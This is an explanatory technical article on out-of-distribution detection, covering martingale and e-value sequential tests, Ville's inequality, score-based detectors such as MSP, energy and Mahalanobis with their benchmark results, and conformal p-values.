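# Out-of-distribution detection with martingales and sequential tests

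## Out-of-distribution inputs, streams and martingales

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data. A model that makes few errors on inputs resembling its training data can make many on other inputs, often with no sign of this in its outputs. Most OOD detectors give each input a score that is higher for more unusual inputs, and flag the input if the score passes a threshold. Other methods use martingales, a tool from probability theory, to add up evidence over a stream of inputs that arrive one at a time while the model is in use. These methods guarantee that the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs, does not exceed a limit the operator sets in advance.

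### Foreign inputs and changed streams

An input can fall outside the training distribution because it shows a new kind of object or because it is a corrupted image of a familiar one. For example, if a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs receives a photograph of a truck, every label it can give is wrong. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, produced corrupted images in a driving simulator, where a neural network estimated the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images and an emergency brake acted on the estimate. Increasing the simulated rain could make the estimate wrong enough to cause a collision.

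Inputs can drift gradually without any single one being strange. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes a fleet of autonomous aircraft that repeatedly taxi along the same runways while their sensors degrade and the light changes. Each image looks much like the one before it, but over time the images stop resembling the training set. Monitoring the system's success rate might not reveal the drift in time. In the paper's example, a bolt can loosen slowly and still work until it suddenly falls out.

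These cases raise two different questions. The first is whether a single input is foreign, and the truck clearly is, even if the next ten thousand pictures are all of pets. The second is whether the distribution behind the stream has changed, and for the ageing sensor only this question has a useful answer. Luo and colleagues hold that a claim about a distribution is arguably impossible without several samples, because one odd input may just be a rare event under the old distribution. They therefore intend their method to inform decisions about later deployments, not to trigger an emergency intervention in the middle of a run.

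The line between the two is less sharp in practice. Heavy rain affects every frame a camera takes, so evidence about the stream builds up quickly. Cai and Koutsoukos report detection within a second in their braking simulation. They used sequences of inputs because a detector that judges each input alone can raise so many false alarms that the vehicle cannot operate properly.

### The null hypothesis

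To test whether a stream has changed, one usually compares it with a reference sample of in-distribution data that was not used to train the score. The null hypothesis is that the stream and the reference sample come from the same distribution. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), this means that the reference observations Y₁, …, Yₙ and the stream X₁, X₂, … are all independent draws from one distribution P, which need not be known. The task is to find an alarm time τ such that, under the null hypothesis, the probability that τ is finite is at most α for every P. It matters that the bound holds for every P, since no one can write down the distribution of, for example, images from a dashboard camera.

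Many martingale methods assume that a sequence is exchangeable, meaning that its joint distribution does not depend on the order of its items. This is slightly weaker than independence, because independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent sequences. One example is repeated tosses of a coin picked at random from a bag of differently biased coins. Early heads make later heads more likely, because they suggest a coin biased towards heads, but reordering a sequence of tosses does not change its probability. De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated in a similar way, by picking a distribution at random and then drawing items independently from it. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012) point out in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* that testing an endless stream for exchangeability therefore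 amounts to testing whether its items are independent draws from a single distribution. Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable even under ordinary conditions, because each frame resembles its neighbours more than distant frames.

### Why repeated checks go wrong

Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of in-distribution inputs exceed. The detector will raise about 50 false flags on 1,000 in-distribution inputs. If the inputs are independent, the chance of no false flag among the first n is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below one half after 14 inputs and below 5% after 59. At one input per second, the chance of a false flag within the first minute is about 95%.

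Testing each input at a stricter level of 0.05/1,000 keeps the chance of any flag among 1,000 normal inputs below 5%. But the engineer must choose the number of inputs in advance, and a live stream has no set length. The stricter level would also miss most slow drifts, in which each input is only slightly more unusual than a normal input.

Running one statistical test on all the inputs seen so far, and repeating it after each new arrival, also raises the risk of false alarms, a problem statisticians call peeking. A p-value falls at or below any given level α with probability at most α if the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that this guarantee holds separately at each sample size but fails for someone who stops at the first p-value below 0.05. With common procedures such as the t-test, that person will eventually reject a true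 null hypothesis with probability 1. Anscombe called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. It remains common. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted looking at whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Psychologists can choose not to look early, but a monitor on a live stream has to check after every input, so its error guarantee must cover all the checks together.

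### Bets and wealth

Martingale methods get such a guarantee by turning the test into a betting game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. Before each observation, the gambler assigns a factor to every possible outcome, and the wealth is then multiplied by the factor for the outcome that occurs. The factors cannot be negative, and their expected value under the null hypothesis, given everything seen so far, can be at most 1. The gambler can otherwise bet in any way and change strategy between rounds.

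Suppose the engineer of a toy detector knows the exact median of the in-distribution scores. Under the null hypothesis, each new score lands above the median with probability one half. A gambler who suspects that the inputs have become more unusual can place a bet that multiplies their wealth by 1.2 if the next score lands above the median and by 0.8 if it lands below. The expected factor is ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair.

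If 50 of the next 100 scores land above the median, the wealth falls to about 0.13. If 60 do, it rises to about 7.5, and after 200 scores with the same 60% share it reaches 56. None of those inputs needs to be unusual by itself, because the evidence lies entirely in the slight excess of scores above the median, the sort of pattern that drift produces. In practice the median is unknown, so the bets are typically on conformal p-values, which rank each new score against the reference scores.

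Write Wₜ for the wealth after t observations and Sₜ for the bet on observation Xₜ. Then W₀ = 1 and

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × Sₜ(Xₜ).

If every bet has an expected factor of exactly 1 under the null hypothesis, the expected value of Wₜ given the past equals Wₜ₋₁. A random process with this property is a martingale. If the expected factor can also be less than 1, the expected value of Wₜ given the past is at most Wₜ₋₁, and the process is a supermartingale. A process that starts at 1 and is a nonnegative martingale or supermartingale under the null hypothesis is called a test martingale, though some authors call the second kind a test supermartingale.

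An e-value is a single nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. The factor from each bet is an e-value, and so is the wealth at any given time. Ramdas and Wang describe an e-value as the payoff of a one-dollar ticket that someone who believes the null hypothesis would be willing to sell. Large e-values count against the null hypothesis, as small p-values do, but a p-value of 0.05 is weaker evidence than an e-value of 20. For any level r, one dollar is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1/r dollars if the p-value is at most r and nothing otherwise. Using the reciprocal of the observed p-value as an e-value amounts to choosing the best such ticket after seeing the result, but a gambler has to buy the ticket in advance.

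### Ville's inequality

Under the null hypothesis the gambler can get lucky, but only to a limited extent. Ville's inequality states that if a test martingale W starts at 1, then for any α between 0 and 1

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so on an unchanged stream the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the stream never ends. With α = 0.01 the threshold is 100. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) repeats a familiar interpretation of this bound, that nobody can double their money in a fair market with probability greater than one half.

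The proof is short. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives it in essentially this form.

1. Let τ be the first time the wealth reaches 1/α, with τ = ∞ if it never does. Imagine a cautious gambler who copies every bet up to time τ and then stops playing, so that the wealth stays where it is.
2. Stopping is the same as betting with a constant factor of 1, which the rules allow, and the decision to stop depends only on the past. The cautious gambler's wealth Zₙ is therefore still a supermartingale that starts at 1, and its expected value is at most 1 at every time n.
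3. If τ ≤ n, then Zₙ is at least 1/α. If not, Zₙ is at least 0. Hence 1 ≥ E[Zₙ] ≥ (1/α) × P(τ ≤ n), which rearranges to P(τ ≤ n) ≤ α.
4. This holds for every n with the same α on the right-hand side. Letting n grow without limit gives P(τ < ∞) ≤ α.

The argument does not require a known distribution, a planned number of observations or a fixed betting strategy. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) illustrates the result with a huge number of simulated wealth paths, each infinitely long, of which only a fraction α ever cross 1/α.

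Fedorova and colleagues ran a martingale test on all 9,298 images in the USPS dataset of handwritten digits, which the US Postal Service collected from zip codes. With the images in their original order, the official training set followed by the test set, one of their betting strategies ended with a wealth of 2.0 × 10¹⁰. By Ville's inequality, an exchangeable sequence has at most a one in 20 billion chance of producing wealth that high. After they randomly shuffled the same images, the final wealth was about 0.01.

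In discrete time the bound is slightly loose, because the wealth usually jumps past the threshold rather than landing exactly on it. Ramdas and Wang simulated the 1.2-or-0.8 bet on a fair coin 10,000 times, and the wealth reached 20 in about 4% of runs. (They also ended a run if the wealth fell to 0.05, which hardly affects the figure.) Invalid bets are a more serious problem. If the expected factor exceeds 1 under the null hypothesis, even slightly, step 2 of the proof fails and the bound is no longer guaranteed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these tests, warns that the bound applies only if the p-values produce valid betting factors given the past. Whether they do depends on how the detector uses its reference sample.

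Ville's inequality also doesn't guarantee that a real shift will be detected. A gambler who never bets satisfies it, but their wealth stays at 1 and they never raise an alarm. How quickly the wealth grows after a shift depends on the score and the bets. The standard measure of this speed is the detection delay, which is the number of inputs between the start of the shift and the alarm. Luo and colleagues note that no method can guarantee a short delay for every shift, because a shift can be arbitrarily small.

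They also write that users should heed any alert from their system, which goes further than the inequality supports. The inequality limits the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, but not the share of alarms that are false, which depends on how often shifts happen. Suppose 1,000 deployments each run a monitor with α = 0.05 and only ten of them experience a shift. The 990 unchanged deployments can produce about 50 false alarms, while the other ten produce at most ten genuine ones. Raising the threshold to 100 reduces the false alarms to about ten, but shifts then take longer to detect.

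### Three ways to count false alarms

Papers on OOD detection and papers on sequential testing often define a low false alarm rate differently. Three measures are in use, and a detector can do well on one and badly on another. The table compares two detectors on a stream of independent inputs whose distribution does not change. One tests each input at the 5% level, and the other raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

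| Measure | Definition | Flag each input at 5% | Alarm at wealth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate per input | Share of in-distribution inputs that get a flag | 5% | Does not apply |
| False-alarm probability | Chance of ever raising an alarm when nothing has changed | 100% | At most 5% |
| Average run length | Expected number of inputs up to the first false alarm | 20 | Infinite |

The infinite entry follows from the one above it. If the false-alarm probability is at most 5%, the monitor never raises an alarm on at least 95% of unchanged streams. The waiting time on those streams is infinite, which makes the average run length infinite too. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) also point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so its false-alarm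 probability is 1.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend using the false-alarm probability when a false alarm would have unacceptable consequences, and the average run length when occasional false alarms are tolerable. The average run length is the usual measure for procedures such as CUSUM, which repeatedly discard old evidence so that they can react to a late change. It can be misleading on its own, however. Few operators would want a monitor that raises a false alarm at the first input half the time and at input 20,000 otherwise, yet its average run length is just over 10,000.

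### From gambling to OOD detection

The inequality is named after Jean Ville, who proved it in 1939. He called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, since a player who starts with one unit and keeps betting until they win the casino's whole capital has little chance of succeeding. Ville wanted to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of random sequences, not to build a statistical test.

Abraham Wald brought the same mathematics into statistics in 1945 with the sequential probability ratio test, though he didn't use the word "martingale". Ramdas and Wang compare his test with the best fixed-sample test on a coin that lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time. The fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses to hold both kinds of error at 5%. Wald's test multiplies a running total by 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, as in the toy detector above, and stops when the total reaches 20 or falls to 0.05.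 In their simulations, it needed about 138 tosses on average when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased. Herbert Robbins and others later developed tests without the lower limit, which never accept the null hypothesis and instead keep collecting data. A martingale monitor on a live stream works this way.

Wald's test requires a formula for the probability of each outcome, which is not available for high-dimensional data such as images. *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2003) removed this requirement by turning each new example into a p-value, based on how strange it is compared with all the examples so far, and then betting on small p-values. Around 2020, researchers began applying this approach to OOD detection for neural networks. Cai and Koutsoukos replaced the older strangeness scores, which required storing the training data or estimating its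 density, with scores from neural networks fast enough for camera images. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, proposed running a martingale alongside any prediction algorithm to detect when it needs retraining.

Luo and colleagues train a network to guess which of two inputs is more recent. If nothing has changed, the guess is much like a coin toss and is right half the time. They bet that it will be right more often. Their alarm threshold is 100, and with the bets they chose, 13 correct guesses in a row are enough to reach it.

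## How score-based detectors judge a single input

A score-based detector flags an input whose score exceeds a threshold and accepts all others. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) compares 28 of the dozens of available scores. Most scores need only a trained classifier, leave its weights unchanged, and differ mainly in which of its internal values they use. Many papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means a familiar input.

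### Scores from logits and features

A neural network classifier works in layers. For an input x, the second-to-last layer produces a long list of numbers, the feature vector z(x). The last layer turns the features into one number for each of the m classes, the logits f₁(x), …, fₘ(x), and the class with the largest logit becomes the prediction. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

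pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

The simplest score, maximum softmax probability (MSP), comes from a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel. It is high when the classifier gives no class a high probability:

s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ(x).

Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020. It skips the division in the softmax formula, so it depends on the size of the logits as well as on the gaps between them:

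s(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)).

Suppose a classifier has three classes, aeroplane, cat and truck, and produces these logits for three images.

| Image | Logits (aeroplane, cat, truck) | Largest probability | MSP score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 1, 5, 0 | 0.976 | 0.024 | −5.02 |
| Faint, cat-like shape | −3, 1, −4 | 0.976 | 0.024 | −1.02 |
| Cat sitting on a truck | 0, 5, 5 | 0.498 | 0.502 | −5.70 |

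For the clear photograph, the exponentials of the logits are 2.72, 148.41 and 1, which sum to 152.13. The probability of "cat" is 148.41/152.13 = 0.976, so the MSP score is 0.024. The energy score is −log 152.13 = −5.02. The logits of the faint shape are all lower by 4. This difference cancels out in the softmax formula, so the MSP score is the same, but the energy score is higher by 4. The cat on the truck has the highest MSP score, even though both objects belong to classes in the training data. Its energy score is the lowest.

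Other scores use the feature vector directly. Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis score in 2018. They compute the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class in the training data and a single covariance matrix V, which describes how features vary around these means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by that variation:

s(x) = minᵢ (z(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z(x) − μᵢ).

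Because of the scaling, a small step in a direction where the features vary little can raise the score more than a large step in a direction where they vary a lot. If uncorrelated features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of 2 in the first direction adds 4 to the score, while a step of 0.5 in the second adds 25.

The nearest-neighbour score, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It requires a stored bank of training features and measures the distance to the k-th closest of them, written z₍ₖ₎:

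s(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Two other scores use a generative model instead of a classifier. A likelihood score is the negative logarithm of the probability density p(x) that a model of the training data assigns to the input. A reconstruction-error score is the difference between the input and a copy that a model rebuilds from a compressed or noisy version of it. The model is expected to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly.

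### Thresholds and error measures

An operator can set the threshold without any OOD examples, using held-out in-distribution data. With 1,000 held-out scores sorted from lowest to highest, a threshold at the 950th accepts 95% of them. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives 95% as a typical choice. Because the held-out scores are a random sample, the share of later in-distribution inputs above the threshold will not be exactly 5%, but with 1,000 scores it is usually within about one percentage point of that. Conformal methods can account for the difference.

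*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, as the fraction of OOD images that get past the threshold when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images. "Positive" here means in-distribution, so a detector with an FPR@95 of 30% misses 30% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of normal inputs. Novello and colleagues instead treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

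AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates OOD inputs from in-distribution inputs across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting as one half. If four in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two OOD inputs score 3.5 and 5, the OOD input scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.875. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. How fast a martingale grows after a shift depends partly on how well its score separates the two groups.

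### Results on broad image benchmarks

Large tests usually use ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the in-distribution data. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on it. For the most accurate classifier, the best detector for each test set missed 1.2% of images in a set of plants, 5.8% in a varied set called OpenImage-O and 33.1% in SSB-hard, whose classes resemble those in ImageNet. These figures are optimistic because an operator who does not know which out-of-distribution inputs will arrive cannot choose the best detector for them in advance.

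Benchmarks often separate near-OOD from far-OOD data. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near-OOD inputs as semantically or visually closer to the training classes. Detectors can miss many more near-OOD inputs than far-OOD ones. When the in-distribution data was CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 37.3% of images from the related dataset CIFAR-100 but none of the handwritten digits in MNIST. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, it missed 60.9% of NINCO, a hand-checked near-OOD set, and 18.2% of Textures, a far-OOD set.

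Part of the ImageNet gap is by design, because OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark suite, divides its ImageNet test sets by how hard they are to detect, not strictly by meaning (*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026). The order of difficulty can also change with the classifier. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best detector missed 16.9% of NINCO but 21.2% of Textures, although some Textures images show ImageNet classes and count as misses when the detector rightly accepts them. Some detectors also struggle with very distant inputs, which is why *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) includes an "extreme" category in its tests.

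The hardest set comes from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier project could not match to any ImageNet class. Two annotators judged each image independently, and a third joined them for disputed cases. They kept 655 images that they could confidently assign to a class outside ImageNet. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, under the label "electric ray". On these images, the best combination of supervised classifier and detector had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. The images are unusually hard because they had already misled human labellers.

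AUROC may not reflect this difficulty. For the most accurate classifier, the best AUROC on these 655 images was 0.842, slightly above the 0.833 on the next-hardest set, but the best FPR@95 was worse, at 65.0% compared with 48.2%. Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a detector with an FPR@95 of 17% catches 83% of the OOD inputs but also flags 5% of the in-distribution ones, so only about one in 60 flagged inputs is OOD.

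No score is best in every case. Wang and colleagues compared the four classical scores on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The test sets in the table are iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants, and ImageNet-O, which contains images from outside the ImageNet classes, selected because ResNet-50 confidently assigns them to ImageNet classes.

| Score | iNaturalist: AUROC | iNaturalist: FPR@95 | ImageNet-O: AUROC | ImageNet-O: FPR@95 |
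|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.938 | 29.7% | 0.623 | 89.6% |
| Energy | 0.942 | 26.0% | 0.704 | 85.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.952 | 26.2% | 0.614 | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.433 | 99.5% | 0.712 | 84.5% |

The Mahalanobis score is worse than chance on iNaturalist but the best of the four on ImageNet-O. One likely reason for the failure on iNaturalist is that, as *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows, the score often depends strongly on the length of the feature vector, so OOD inputs with short vectors look familiar. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length largely removes the problem, and the corrected score beat nearest neighbours in every case the paper considers. Versions of it were also the best detectors for most of the classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested on their 655 images.

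A detector's performance also depends on how the classifier was trained, so a result from one classifier is a weak guide to another, even if both have the same architecture. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. The best detector, SCALE, which rescales the network's activations, had an average rank of only 5.15 among the 21. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and training method explained another 21%, far more than the detector or the training method did alone. AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50 and then fell slightly.

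Some published gains also reflect how researchers tune detectors and build the tests. They often choose a detector's settings using OOD data from the benchmark, and *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) finds that part of the resulting gain disappears when the OOD dataset changes. In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), Ray reports an average AUROC of 0.948 on CIFAR-10 for a Mahalanobis method that uses several layers, compared with 0.897 for nearest neighbours. But Ray trained the method's final stage on 5,000 images of house numbers from SVHN and used other SVHN images as one of the three test sets.

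An error in the test data can make a working detector appear to fail. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents. Memos, the supposedly out-of-distribution class, were in the data used to train the classifier and fit the detector, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

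### Single-domain data, time series and materials

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain varied scenes, but many deployed models process only one kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested eight single-domain datasets and found that standard classifiers could have an FPR@95 above 50% even on images from a completely different domain.

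Their explanation is that training does little to make a network represent properties that all classes share. Every tissue slide in a dataset may have the same stain and magnification, for example, so these properties do not help to tell the classes apart. The network's features shrink towards the few directions that separate the classes. In six of the eight datasets, the effective number of feature dimensions fell to roughly the number of classes. A photograph of a street differs from a tissue slide mostly in ways that these features leave out. The Mahalanobis score magnifies deviations in directions where training features hardly vary, but this does not help if the network also suppresses those directions for foreign inputs. MSP and energy are computed from the logits, which depend on the same features, so they fail for the same reason.

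Yang and colleagues also tried features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a broad collection of images. With these features, a detector missed only 1.09% of images from other domains but 81.21% of images from unseen classes within the same domain. General-purpose features therefore work for detecting a street scene among tissue slides, but not an unknown type of tissue. Using DINOv2 to guide the training of ordinary classifiers lowered the nearest-neighbour score's FPR@95 on other domains by about 13 percentage points on average.

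Detectors rank differently on time series. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on half the classes in each of 13 datasets, including handwriting and epilepsy recordings, and used the other half as OOD data. This is harder than the common test, which takes OOD data from another dataset, so a detector may only have to tell brain signals from heart signals. Most detectors developed for images were unreliable, including ReAct and DICE, which modify a network's activations or weights. The best methods modelled the features of each class, for example by compressing them and measuring the reconstruction error.

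On materials data, every unsupervised detector in *MOOD* (2026) had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance (0.5) across 264 settings. Distance-based scores were the strongest family, but choosing the best one in each setting still gave an average of only 0.553. Supervised probes, which learn from labelled examples, averaged 0.543. This suggests that the models' features often contain little information about whether an input is out of distribution.

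### Why a confident classifier can miss a foreign input

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the training classes, so a standard classifier cannot assign probability to "none of these". Training also rewards only the features that separate those classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cars and trucks, which may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

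They showed a similar failure with a network trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified about 95% of test images correctly, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Nothing in its training had required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, the logit-based scores had an average FPR@95 above 60%. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had the same problem, with an FPR@95 above 92% on two other text datasets.

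A classifier can also be uncertain about normal inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, like the cat on the truck, so more than one label may be reasonable. The energy score handled such a picture well in the three-logit example, but in these experiments logit-based scores as a group separated such photographs from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliarity

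Li and colleagues conclude that a better formula could not repair these faults. They argue that uncertainty about which known label is correct is a different quantity from the probability that an input comes from another distribution. They make the same criticism of distance-based scores, since an input can come from another distribution without having unusual features. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues restate the argument and say that the confusion is most harmful for near-OOD inputs.

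Some researchers argue that detectors should use epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having limited data. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited in-distribution data, a model would become certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but out-of-distribution inputs would still exist.

They also reject likelihood as a general solution, using an example with two normal distributions. In-distribution values have mean 0, OOD values have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the in-distribution data gives low likelihood to values far from 0 on either side, which yields an AUROC of about 0.86. Using the value itself as the score gives 0.92 because OOD values tend to be larger, but choosing that score requires knowing where the OOD values are.

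*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, takes the opposing view. It recommends model uncertainty as the best method for OOD detection because it directly measures what the model knows about a prediction. This argument is partly persuasive if the purpose is to catch unreliable outputs. Flagging the cat-and-truck picture is a mistake for OOD detection, but a person may still want to check the label. However, model uncertainty does not help with the dog that the classifier confidently calls a cat.

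Evidence from Krumpl and colleagues suggests that the objection applies much more to some scores than to others. They measured how well detectors separate OOD images from familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. If a score mostly reflects doubt about the label, it should do badly on this task. MSP's AUROC fell from 0.907 when the familiar images were correctly classified to 0.677 when they were misclassified. For nearest neighbours it fell only from 0.891 to 0.840, and for GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, it stayed at 0.897.

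*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites two explanations for why imperfect scores work as often as they do. Kamoi and Kobayashi traced the success of the Mahalanobis score to information in the features that is not useful for classification. Pearce and colleagues found that the structure of trained networks tends to make softmax confidence lower on unfamiliar inputs. In Balachandran's corrected document tests, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores reached AUROCs between about 0.85 and 0.94 on classes the classifier had never seen.

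These results show that such scores can be useful, but they don't provide a general justification for them. Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training improves detection, but they found that even for the largest model they tested, a linear classifier trained on the OOD examples themselves could not fully separate OOD features from in-distribution ones.

Not knowing the foreign classes can hurt detection more than poor features do. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this with models that compare images with text, scoring each image by how closely it matched the ImageNet class names compared with a list of other names. The best FPR@95 on their 655 images was about 51% when the list contained related classes suggested by a language model, but fell to 6% when it contained the true names of the foreign classes. The features were therefore good enough to separate the images, but in practice nobody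 knows the right names in advance.

Reducing an input to a single score also limits what a detector can detect. Jaziri and colleagues prove that if sufficiently different inputs can share a score, some other distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the training distribution. No threshold on the score can detect a change to one of these distributions, and neither can a martingale that bets only on the score, however long the stream runs.

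## Ranking each new input with conformal p-values

The toy detector needed the median of the in-distribution scores, which is unknown in practice. Ranking a new score against reference scores avoids this problem. If a new score and nine reference scores all come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, whatever that distribution is. A conformal p-value converts this rank into a number between 0 and 1 that is small for unusual inputs.

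### Definition and a worked example

Write s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ for the reference scores and sₙ for the new score. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, defines the p-value as

pₙ = (#{i : sᵢ > sₙ} + θₙ × #{i : sᵢ = sₙ}) / n,

where # means "the number of", i runs from 1 to n, and θₙ is a random number from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The new score counts as equal to itself, so the second number is at least 1.

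Suppose the nine reference scores are 1.2, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 4.4 and 5.0, and the new score is 4.0. Two reference scores are higher, and only the new score itself equals 4.0, so p = (2 + θ)/10. If θ is 0.4, the p-value is 0.24. A new score of 4.4 ties with a reference score, which gives p = (1 + 2θ)/10, a value between 0.1 and 0.3. A new score above 5.0 gives p = θ/10, which is at most 0.1.

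Under the null hypothesis, and without ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. Each place corresponds to an interval of length 0.1, and θ determines a random point inside it. The p-value is therefore uniform on [0, 1], so it falls at or below 0.05 with probability exactly 5%. Ties do not change this, because two tied scores share two neighbouring intervals.

Some authors leave out the random number and count every tie in full, which is the same as setting θ = 1. The p-value in the first example is then 0.3. This version is conservative because it never gives a smaller p-value. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that these p-values are still independent along an exchangeable stream if no two scores are equal, but warns that ties can destroy the independence. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* likewise obtains exact error rates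 only after adding the random number. The drawback of adding it is that two people who run the same monitor on the same data can get slightly different p-values. With 1,000 distinct scores, the difference is at most 0.001.

### From one input to a stream

In the original form of the method, each input joins the reference sample after the monitor has ranked it. The first input is ranked against the initial reference scores, the second against those and the first input's score, and so on. If the whole sequence is exchangeable, the resulting p-values are independent as well as uniform.

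To see why, suppose the three scores 1, 2 and 3 arrive in random order, so that all six orders are equally likely.

| Order of arrival | Is the second score higher than the first? | Place of the third score among all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Highest |
| 1, 3, 2 | Yes | Middle |
| 2, 3, 1 | Yes | Lowest |
| 2, 1, 3 | No | Highest |
| 3, 1, 2 | No | Middle |
| 3, 2, 1 | No | Lowest |

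Every combination of ranks occurs exactly once, so knowing how the second score ranked does not help predict how the third will rank.

The general proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* works backwards from the end of the stream. With random tie-breaking, it goes as follows.

1. Pick a time t. Imagine an observer who knows which items arrived up to time t, but not in what order, and who also knows every later item. If the sequence is exchangeable, each of the first t items is equally likely to have arrived last. For this observer, pₜ is therefore uniform on [0, 1].
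2. Each later p-value ranks an item against everything that came before it. Reordering the first t items does not affect any of these comparisons, so the observer can already work out pₜ₊₁, pₜ₊₂ and all later p-values, given their random numbers.
3. It follows that pₜ is uniform even for someone who knows all the later p-values. Since this is true for every t, the p-values are independent.

Step 2 needs the growing reference because, if the monitor compared every input with the first score alone, the observer would have to know which item came first. In the table, the second score is higher than the first in three of the six orders, and in two of those three the third score is also higher than the first. One high result therefore raises the chance of another from one half to two thirds, even though nothing has changed. Methods that keep the reference fixed have to correct for this dependence.

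The theorem also covers finite exchangeable sequences, so a randomly shuffled dataset produces independent, uniform p-values even if the original order did not. Shuffling is therefore a convenient way to check a monitor for false alarms.

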